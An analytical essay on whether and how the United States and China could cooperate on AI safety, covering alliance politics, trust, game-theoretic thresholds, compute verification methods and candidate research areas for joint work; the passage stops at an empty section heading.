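Reuters reported in *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) that in August 2026 the American government was preparing a letter telling its partners that they could not belong to both American and Chinese groups. The draft, which had not yet been sent, was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, Diarra noted in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (2026). Kazakhstan had already joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

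Washington argues that countries should have to choose because a partner with access to sensitive American technology might pass it to China. That worry is reasonable for chips, but less convincing as an objection to a country also attending meetings in Shanghai on AI governance. The draft reportedly described the two sides' initiatives as duplicative, but securing minerals and chips differs from setting rules. The AI Opportunity Statement overlaps more with WAICO, since both promise to spread AI to more countries.

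A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, answered that countries had the right to choose their own partners, and that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). State media were harsher. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) called the American demand coercive and contrasted it with China's "openness". This contrast flatters China too much, because Beijing was itself considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews. But the demand for exclusive membership fits Chinese fears of containment better than any other part of the American policy.

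### Whether the allies trust Washington

An ally that depends on American models needs to believe that the American government will not cut it off. In June 2026 the American commerce department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. A company in Britain or Germany that had built a service on either model had to do without it for nearly three weeks, and its own government had no formal say in the order. Lawfare, an American law and security publication, later described the American government's approach to new models as effectively a licensing system.

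The same order gave Beijing evidence that Washington can control at least one of its leading laboratories. A government that can take a model off the market within days could probably enforce an agreed limit if it wanted to. The allies could instead see the order as a sign of their dependence on the United States.

Werbach argues that under Biden "American AI" included technology from allies that accepted shared commitments, while under Trump it means AI that runs on American-controlled chips and models, wherever the customer is. This change gives allies less reason to expect influence over American policy in return for their loyalty. Werbach also raises the possibility that the United States will end up closer to China than to most other Western democracies on government use of AI. American immigration officers, for example, want more facial recognition, which the EU's AI Act restricts.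 If American and Chinese positions did converge, the two countries might work together against limits that Europeans want.

People in allied countries are wary of both powers. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. The survey included non-allied countries such as India and Nigeria, so the medians do not reflect allied opinion alone. It was also conducted before the order to Anthropic, and people can think a government regulates badly without expecting it to break its promises.

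In response to other Pew questions that year, more than half of Canadians named the United States as their country's most important ally, and more than half also named it as the greatest threat. An allied government could probably win public support for an AI agreement with Washington, but it might have to explain to voters why they should rely on American restraint as well as China's.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

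On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out its four principles in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
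- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact has no members yet. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain is trying to bring them into the same agreement, as it did at Bletchley. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising Politico in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), reports that Britain will first seek consensus on technical standards for advanced AI. The headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain might settle for a smaller group if either country refuses.

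Washington is the harder of the two to persuade. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reports that, before a G20 meeting in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The meeting produced the G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a text about productivity and growth. All members, including China and Russia, backed its light approach to regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The headline of Euronews' 19 November report, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), sums up the two leaders' positions. Burnham's principles may avoid one American objection, because existing national institutes could do the checking and no new body would be required.

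China's public position is closer to Burnham's, but China prefers another forum. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. China's support for the September text shows that it will accept a G20 agreement that requires little, but not that it would let independent experts examine Chinese laboratories.

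Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has called Britain an "honest broker" because of its expertise and its ties with the EU, the United States and China. Within a day of that report, he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in his first speech to the United Nations, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). Britain also belongs to Pax Silica. Chinese officials who remember Paris could reasonably doubt that Britain would report an American breach.

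Burnham could reduce that doubt by demonstrating British independence at some risk to Britain. If the AI Security Institute published a serious finding against an American laboratory when Washington wanted it kept quiet, Beijing would have evidence of that independence that no speech could provide. Britain would risk losing American cooperation, which the institute needs to test American models.

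### Whether democracies should agree first

Some people in the West want democracies to agree among themselves before approaching China. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for an ambitious version of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, gain a clear lead in AI, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that stopped competing with it. In a more modest version, the allies would settle only their own rules and test methods before speaking to Beijing.

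The modest version has practical advantages. Allies already share secrets, so they could test inspections on each other's laboratories and find the faults before relying on such inspections with a rival. A common position would also make it harder for Beijing to offer each ally a separate deal.

The objection is that China would be brought in only after the text was finished. It would then have to accept rules written by its rivals or risk being called irresponsible for refusing. Chinese officials who already suspect that talk of safety is a cover for containing China would take this as confirmation.

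The record only partly supports this objection. China signed the Paris statement 15 months after the allies had left it out of the testing deal at Bletchley, and it backed the G20 text about two weeks after condemning the American plan to make countries choose. Being left out of one arrangement did not stop it from joining another. But neither text required China to give up much, so its support for them is little evidence of how it would treat a demanding limit drafted without it.

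Amodei's version is much more likely to frighten Beijing. A coalition that openly seeks a decisive lead acts as a greedy state would, whatever its members intend, and China would expect to lose more by holding back. China might eventually accept the coalition's terms from a position of weakness, but it would have strong reason to race before the lead became decisive.

The terms of an agreement among the democracies probably matter more than whether they agree first. An agreement to restrain their own companies would offer Beijing some reassurance, because a coalition bent on dominance would be less willing to make that sacrifice. Securing their chips and barring members from joining WAICO, China's organisation, would require them to give up much less and would not provide that reassurance. If the allies do go first, they would alarm Beijing less by starting with limits on themselves, publishing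 the terms and letting other countries join without leaving WAICO.

The larger difficulty is that the democracies disagree. The European Union has a binding AI law, Britain wants international standards, and Washington opposes new oversight bodies. They may not reach a common position until the United States has another president.

### Singapore as a host

Singapore has so far been able to host experts from both sides. In April 2025 it held the conference behind the Singapore Consensus, a joint statement of research priorities, and Li takes this as evidence that a third country can provide a venue acceptable to both powers. It also hosted Trump's first summit with Kim Jong Un in 2018. Xiao considers such venues essential because Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet. Researchers need to know that attending a technical discussion will not make it harder to travel later.

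Singapore was among the first signatories of Pax Silica, so it is not neutral about AI supply chains, and Beijing has reason to be cautious about it. Washington also has reason to be cautious, because Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the alleged chip smuggling, is Singaporean. These ties may help as much as they hurt, since neither power can regard Singapore as simply on the other's side.

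Governments also need to trust a host less than an inspector. A host only has to grant visas, keep discussions confidential and let participants leave. If Singapore offered to certify that laboratories were complying with a limit, Washington and Beijing would both have to be as sure of its independence as Beijing would have to be of Britain's. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, might be another host, but a rule against belonging to both would force it to give up one of the ties that make it useful.

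## Whether trust has to come before cooperation

A host or inspector that both sides accept would be of little use if Washington and Beijing had to trust each other before they could begin. Many officials assume that they do. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Cooperation exposes a state to exploitation by its partner.
2. A state accepts that exposure only if it trusts the partner.
3. The United States and China do not trust each other.
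4. Cooperation between them therefore has to wait until they do.

Cooperation usually exposes a state to exploitation, but sometimes only slightly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides gained from preventing an accident, and that the early designs were simple enough to share without giving away weapons secrets. Even a hostile Soviet government could have done little harm with them.

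The claim that a state accepts exposure only if it trusts its partner is the weakest part of the argument. A state may also accept exposure because it expects cheating to do it little harm. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Its rivals had signed without needing to trust it, but the treaty did not restrain it. Governments thought chemical weapons were more useful in war, and they took decades to agree on a ban because they first wanted a way to check compliance.

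Agreements between rivals are common, and the Carnegie Endowment defines arms control as military cooperation "between potential adversaries". According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, states have reached such agreements both when relations were tense and when they were better.

The United States and China clearly lack strategic mutual trust. But the argument that they must build trust before cooperating works only if they also lack the minimum trust that a particular step requires, which may be much less.

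Even if all three premises were true, waiting would make sense only if trust could grow in the meantime. Trust might grow if a new leader took over or one side showed restraint without being asked. But governments learn how far they can rely on each other largely by dealing with each other, so refusing to cooperate removes much of the evidence that could build trust. The argument is more convincing when it is limited to cases where secret cheating could do a state grave harm. In those cases, the state needs either a good deal of trust or a good chance of detecting cheating.

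### Four views of what comes first

According to Xiao, people in China's diplomatic and security culture usually see trust as "a precondition for cooperation rather than its natural byproduct". When distrust is deep, they tend to think building joint institutions for a sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit. Xiao thinks AI is changing this logic, because a system that escapes control can do damage across borders and alliances. Limited cooperation would then depend more on a shared understanding of the danger than on strategic trust.

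Some Americans make an argument that sounds similar. At the World Economic Forum, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI companies can't slow down because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology, and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them (tomsmilton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). Amodei's objection is about enforcement, so good enough inspection might resolve it, but inspection would not satisfy an official who insisted on trust first.

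In what Xiao calls the Western view, governments can build trust gradually through rules, mechanisms and transparency. Verification fits this view because, according to Harack and colleagues, it not only detects and deters cheating but also gives an honest government a regular, official way to show that it is keeping its word. Rathbun objected that states with no trust at all would not agree to set up such institutions in the first place. The objection is sound, but how much trust an institution needs depends on its design. The American Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War, but after the Second it accepted the United Nations, whose charter gave the great powers a veto.

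A third group thinks that interests and checks are enough for cooperation. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each government's policies happen to help the others without anyone adjusting them. Governments need to cooperate only where their policies conflict or might conflict, so conflict is not evidence that cooperation is impossible. Keohane argues that shared rules and institutions can help even self-interested governments cooperate, and that they are easier to maintain than to create.

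Cook, Hardin and Levi's *Cooperation Without Trust?* makes a similar case about people and organisations. An employer who monitors a worker can give them great responsibility without much trust, and business partners can trade because courts will enforce their contracts. Distrust can even help, because it leads people to build safeguards. Their example is the American founders, who created checks and balances because they distrusted government.

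Both books are less reassuring about a limit on frontier AI than about ordinary business. Keohane writes about the world economy, where a country that discovers a broken trade promise can usually retaliate before the loss becomes dangerous. Courts can enforce many of the contracts that Cook and colleagues describe, but no court could force Washington or Beijing to shut down a data centre. Governments would have to monitor compliance and punish violations themselves.

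Sheehan's proposal of July 2026, "AI safety in parallel", requires less than any of these. Each government would make AI safer at home because its own security required it, whatever the other did. Talks would let the two sides exchange safety practices and see roughly what the other was doing, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" and wants the talks to build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its dangers. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, similarly calls for enough visibility to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse to race in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

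This works well when a precaution is worth taking on its own. A company that keeps its AI agents from escaping protects both countries, and its government has reason to require this even if the other government does nothing. Keohane's term for such a situation is harmony. But if a precaution delays a model by a year, the government has to consider whether its rival will accept a similar delay, as in the one-round game.

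Seeing what the other side is doing can also make matters worse if it is alarming. Thorbecke reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results alongside any model release over the past year. An American official might take that as a reason to help, or as proof that China is neglecting safety. Even modest talks can revive Chinese fears of containment. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, voiced those fears before the official dialogue.

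### Whether the disagreement is cultural

Official Chinese statements give some support to Xiao's contrast. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Lin Jian, the foreign ministry spokesperson, said the sales had damaged mutual trust and the political atmosphere for talks.

China has, however, accepted rules and transparency with countries it had good reason to be wary of. In 1996 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to exchange information about military forces near their shared borders. A year later the five agreed to limit those forces and allow inspections, less than thirty years after China and the Soviet Union had fought there. China also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Its members accept routine inspections of chemical plants and can ask inspectors to visit a suspicious site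 at short notice.

Western governments sometimes require trust before they cooperate. They limited the Bletchley testing deal to like-minded countries, and since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to fear that inspectors would discover how weak British forces were. France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker.

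Britain and France were both Western democracies, so their disagreement is better explained by what each stood to lose from exposure than by political culture. The same may be true of China, which for decades had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relied partly on secrecy to protect them. The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. A way to check data centres without exposing secrets should make Beijing more willing to accept inspection if exposure is its main concern. If Beijing still refused until relations improved, Xiao's cultural explanation would look stronger.

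### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two parts. A government has to show that the AI work it declares follows the rules, and that it is doing no undeclared work. The second is much harder to prove, because letting visitors into one laboratory doesn't show that there isn't another.

AI chips are the best place to start, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that three companies make the special memory these processors need. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. As a last resort, they could stop production. The plan would also have to cover the Chinese factories that make AI chips for Huawei.

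Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Inspectors would also need to test what they counted, because the Megaspeed defendants allegedly passed inspections by displaying replica servers.

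Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites with different numbers of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The training times are rough calculations that assume each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about two-fifths of an H100's maximum. Proposed limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

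| Chips at the hidden site | Power | What an observer could see | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for such a small building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container | 8 years | 800 years |

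A computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all of the smaller ones. The test did not include deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tries to conceal its sites, outsiders can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about ten months.

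Judging by these figures, a high limit would probably be fairly hard to break in secret at one small site. But a developer might link many small sites, and if this lost no efficiency, a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would match one with 100,000. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a dangerous capability, so governments would have to lower the limit over time, which would make secret breaches easier.

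The main task at a known data centre is to show that nobody is using it for a forbidden training run. Operators could keep a record of what their chips do, and inspectors could check the record by rerunning a sample of the work. If the recorded work accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a forbidden run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check such records from outside. A device makes a short digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving the data centre. If inspectors later question the record, the operator has to show that the declared work matches those fingerprints. Finding undeclared sites would require other methods. Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler measure of slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions,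 but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently.

Inspectors may also need to test a model without seeing how it works. Confidential computing, a feature of some current chips, lets inspectors run a program on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the non-profit OpenMined and Britain's AI Security Institute in which each party kept its own data private. Harack thinks the technology is probably secure enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from American or Chinese hackers. A secure test must also measure the right property, and Scher and Thiergart warn that researchers still don't know how to test for many important ones.

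Rules on AI in weapons are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the ability to verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. To allow verification, armies would have to let rivals examine the software on equipment they may use in a war.

### How long the tools would take to build

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could, with relatively little preparation, offer some assurance that governments are complying with an agreement before the technology to verify it is ready. They can't say how well these methods would work, since a government might involve only a few loyal people in a breach.

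Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design and install some monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect a more ambitious device, a secure processor attached to an existing chip, to take less than two years to design and test. Building new monitoring functions into the chips themselves would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace much of the existing stock. Proving that a chip contained no secret functions would also be difficult, because a complete examination would destroy it.

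Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a full system for checking compliance with rules on data centres would take a few years of serious work, and Harack gave much the same estimate in April 2026. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress. They wrote that the world still lacked these tools, in a letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A government that wants an inspected limit in 2029 therefore has reason to fund the tools now, even if it has no agreement to check.

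### How checking lowers the trust required

Inspection can be useful without being perfect. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told senators in 1988 that "100 percent verification" did not exist, but that the checks in a new treaty on nuclear missiles were good enough. The one-round game shows why this position can be reasonable.

In the earlier example, the loss from holding back alone (k) was 4, the gain from racing alone (t) was 0.5, and the threshold was about 89 per cent. Suppose that inspectors now catch cheating with a probability of 0.8. They catch it early enough to reduce the loss from 4 to 0.25 and the cheat's gain to nothing. The expected loss is

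0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1,

and the expected gain from cheating is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Putting these values into the formula k / (1 + k − t) gives 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53. A government that was 60 per cent sure its rival would hold back would race without inspection but hold back with it.

Inspection has an even larger effect on a greedy government. Without inspection, a government that gains 1.5 from successful cheating prefers cheating to mutual restraint, which is worth 1. With inspection, it expects to gain only 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.3, from cheating, so it prefers mutual restraint and will hold back if it is at least 59 per cent sure that its rival will too. The government does not have to become less ambitious for this to work, but it must believe that inspectors will catch a breach and that its rival will respond.

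Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that, with enough monitoring, "there is no need for trust". This is true if monitoring exposes every breach before it does any harm. If inspectors caught every breach but the honest government still lost 0.25 each time, the threshold would be 0.2. If inspectors found a secret project only after it had produced a decisive lead, k would still be 4 and t 0.5, so the threshold would remain at 0.89.

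The example also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors mistook a large medical project for a forbidden training run, an honest government might face punishment or lose faith in the agreement. The two sides would need a way to examine a suspicious result before either acted on it.

### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why states often refuse inspections that would seem to help them. An arms agreement has to be transparent enough for each side to detect cheating, but secure enough that inspectors don't learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

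One of their examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government had no forbidden weapons to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The obstruction convinced other governments that Iraq was hiding something, which contributed to the 2003 war.

The same problem limited what the great powers could agree on. Between the world wars, their most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk of exposure was fairly mild.

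The worked example can include the harm from exposed secrets. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.2, from holding back under inspection. Without an agreement, both sides race and get 0. If the government expects to lose more than 0.2 through exposed secrets, it should refuse the agreement, even though it trusts its rival enough to keep to one. Inspection may also give the other side a new reason to attack or cheat. If an inspector finds that a data centre is poorly defended, the inspector's government will be more tempted to break in.

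An AI inspection that recorded a data centre's work might reveal how a company trains its models, which customers it serves and what the army uses the data centre for. Inspectors who knew where every chip was would also know which sites to bomb. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related difficulty, that states want to restrain military uses of a technology without limiting its civilian uses. In a data centre that does both kinds of work, inspectors might have to look through a lot of permitted work to find what is forbidden.

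Software may reduce the problem in a way that was impossible with missiles. A human inspector remembers everything of interest, but both governments can examine a program and confirm that it reports only whether a rule has been broken. Harack proposes running such programs in a secure data centre that both sides oversee, which would also keep the contents of the inspectors' tests secret.

The two governments would still have to believe that the building, its computers and its network were secure. They could jointly supervise the manufacture of simple monitoring devices in older factories, whose methods are less secret, but they could not fully examine the most advanced chips. Such tools might make inspection acceptable for commercial data centres within a few years, but an army would be less likely to accept inspection of the computers it depends on in wartime.

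### How much trust each depth of cooperation needs

The figures in the following table are invented, but they use the same formula and scale as the earlier examples.

| Form of cooperation | Loss if exploited (k) | Gain from exploiting (t) | Minimum trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging warnings | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Comparing terms and test methods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Joint research or testing | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
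| A limit without inspection | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |
| A limit with half of cheating caught | 2.1 | 0.25 | 74% |
| A limit with four-fifths of cheating caught | 1 | 0.1 | 53% |

A warning requires little trust from the receiver, who can often check it before acting. The sender may need more trust if the warning reveals a weakness that others could exploit.

When governments compare test methods, each can choose what to share. Inspection helps less here than with a limit, because nobody can take knowledge back or monitor everything a partner does with it. Harack and colleagues conclude that a government should share knowledge only if it could tolerate that knowledge being misused. Sharing a list of definitions could require almost no trust, while sharing a test that includes instructions for making a pathogen could require a great deal.

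Joint testing depends just as much on the subject. A shared laboratory makes it easy for each side to check whether the other is contributing what it promised, but not what the other does with the results at home. If the two governments kept to a subject with little military value, k might be well below 1.

Limits on development or use require the most trust when nobody can check compliance, but inspection also lowers the trust they require the most. In the table, a well-inspected limit requires less trust than joint testing. Governments can't yet inspect limits that well. The inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers available now might catch half of all cheating at best, which would leave the trust threshold at 74 per cent. A government with less trust than that could still agree to limits if it could survive the other side breaking them, and postpone those whose breach would be more dangerous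 until better tools were ready.

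## What rivals can work on together at acceptable risk

Governments that can't yet check compliance with a limit on frontier AI can still work together where a betrayal would do them little harm. In selective collaboration, rivals cooperate on a few chosen subjects and continue to compete on the rest. In the late 1980s, for example, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests, while their governments kept thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

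Rivals can work together on a subject at acceptable risk if both sides gain from the work, neither gives away an advantage it wants to keep, and each can withstand failure. Failure could mean that the partner cheats, secrets leak, or the project collapses after a political quarrel. In the one-round game, the last two conditions limit both the gain from exploiting a partner (t) and the loss from being exploited (k), so the work requires less trust.

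Rivals don't have to gain equally from working together. The United States benefited from giving the Soviet Union designs for nuclear safety locks, even though the knowledge went only one way. But some subjects are too risky even when both sides would gain a lot. Joint research on AI that finds flaws in software would help each country fix its hospitals' computers, but it would also teach each how to break into the other's.

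### Comparing research areas by risk

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to check for lost advantages and costly failures before anyone shares anything. They consider four things that could go wrong when rivals cooperate on AI safety research:

- The work advances the most capable AI everywhere, including abilities that could do harm.
- It helps a rival's AI to catch up or pull ahead.
- It exposes other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks, for example, researchers need to know where those networks are weak.
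- It gives a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

They rate four research areas against these risks. Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a standard for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety experiments. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

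| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

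Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because writing them mostly involves recording what both sides already know, and neither side has to give the other access to its models or data centres. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often push for standards that suit them.

In verification research, the partners can use only facts that both already have. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed countries to fly over each other's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. One side could still build a hidden flaw into a jointly designed device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

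Sharing computers is riskier because a partner could use them to build something harmful, although the other side would be more likely to notice than if the partner used its own. Working together on evaluations can reveal techniques for getting better performance from a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased content reveal much less, so Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against all joint work on evaluations.

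The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, so a subject could score "minimal" throughout because it doesn't matter much. The ratings date from early 2025, and tests of hacking ability have probably become more sensitive since then because models have become much better at hacking.

Researchers already cooperate far more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and has remained so. But Americans write a large majority of their AI safety papers without a foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they can't show whether joint work declined after the chip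 controls of October 2022.

### Where official and company documents agree

Two governments are more likely to gain from working together on a problem that worries them both, so Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of 44 policy and company documents is useful for choosing subjects for cooperation. They took the government documents from a public database and a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. They added 16 company documents, 13 of them Chinese, and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

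Two members of the team separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion. An overlap was strong if most or all of the material agreed, and moderate if the two countries shared some ideas but differed in important ways.

The overlap on remedies was strong for only two: using AI to improve safety, for example by finding weaknesses in software, and consulting companies and outside experts. It was moderate for watermarks, registration of models, outside audits and several kinds of testing. For instance, the American documents treated outside audits as desirable in themselves, while an Alibaba paper treated them as an option for companies that can't do their own testing.

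Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a different forum for each kind of subject. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products. An industry group that labels AI-generated content would involve Chinese companies. Unofficial dialogues would take up newer ideas, such as requiring developers to register models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

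Rivals can agree about a danger and still be unable to work on it together safely. The United States and China both want to stop thieves from copying the files that contain a trained model, but each suspects the other of trying to steal them. They could agree on how to describe good security, but neither should tell the other how it protects a particular laboratory.

Reliability standards for commercial products look like the best subject for cooperation when the two studies are read together. The documents overlapped strongly on reliability, and writing standards carries little risk. Tests for dangerous abilities would be more valuable, but there is less agreement on them and cooperating is riskier. The studies are not fully independent, because Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of both. The forum also organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, so it has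 an interest in finding subjects for them to discuss.

### The Brookings proposals of 2026

Several proposals from the Brookings Institution in 2026 start with misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other groups outside government. The United States and China could both be victims, and neither has to limit its own AI programme to reduce the danger. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published before the leaders' meeting in May, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan says such work "does not require broad trust". He proposes shared but non-binding safety guidelines, limited exchanges about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline.

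The guidelines meet all three conditions fairly well. They would make it harder for a terrorist refused by an American model to get the same help from a Chinese one, or the other way round. Washington would lose little by following them even if Beijing ignored them, since it doesn't want American models to help terrorists anyway.

Exchanges about misuse are harder. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, includes a longer version of Chan's proposals, in which the governments could share examples of what users asked, how the model answered and who might be responsible. This could show a rival how a company detects misuse. Beijing might also call a dissident an extremist and ask for information about them. Sharing methods of attack without users' names would avoid the worst of these risks, but it would also make it harder to catch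 the people responsible.

Two Chinese contributors to the same collection mostly support Chan. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to address specific problems, proceed in small separate steps, and not hold back poorer countries' development. Separate steps would limit the damage from a failure, because a quarrel over one project need not end the others. Zheng Lefeng objects that an agreement between two countries can't be enough, since attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, doubts that even good safeguards will work while the major powers are using advanced technology against each other.

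*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange methods without bargaining over them. It suggests three subjects: AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. As in Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", neither side's precautions would depend on the other's. The governments would agree on red lines later, if at all, once the talks had restored a minimum of trust.

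MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the talks away from export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models, and Chinese access to the best American models. Access is especially sensitive. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, but refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Excluding these subjects would protect the talks from some disputes, but the two sides would still need at least to compare ways of making open-weight models safer, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Their proposal would allow this comparison.

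Chinese experts have also suggested less sensitive subjects. Xiao considers misuse the most promising area for early cooperation, but thinks it may be easiest to show goodwill on child protection and AI's effects on jobs. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao adds disaster forecasting and early warning of epidemics. Child protection is a good candidate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the science of preventing AI-generated images of child abuse is fairly mature, and that the main need is common standards and wider use. A joint project would expose few military secrets but would not help prevent cyberattacks or epidemics.

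### Testing for dangerous biological knowledge

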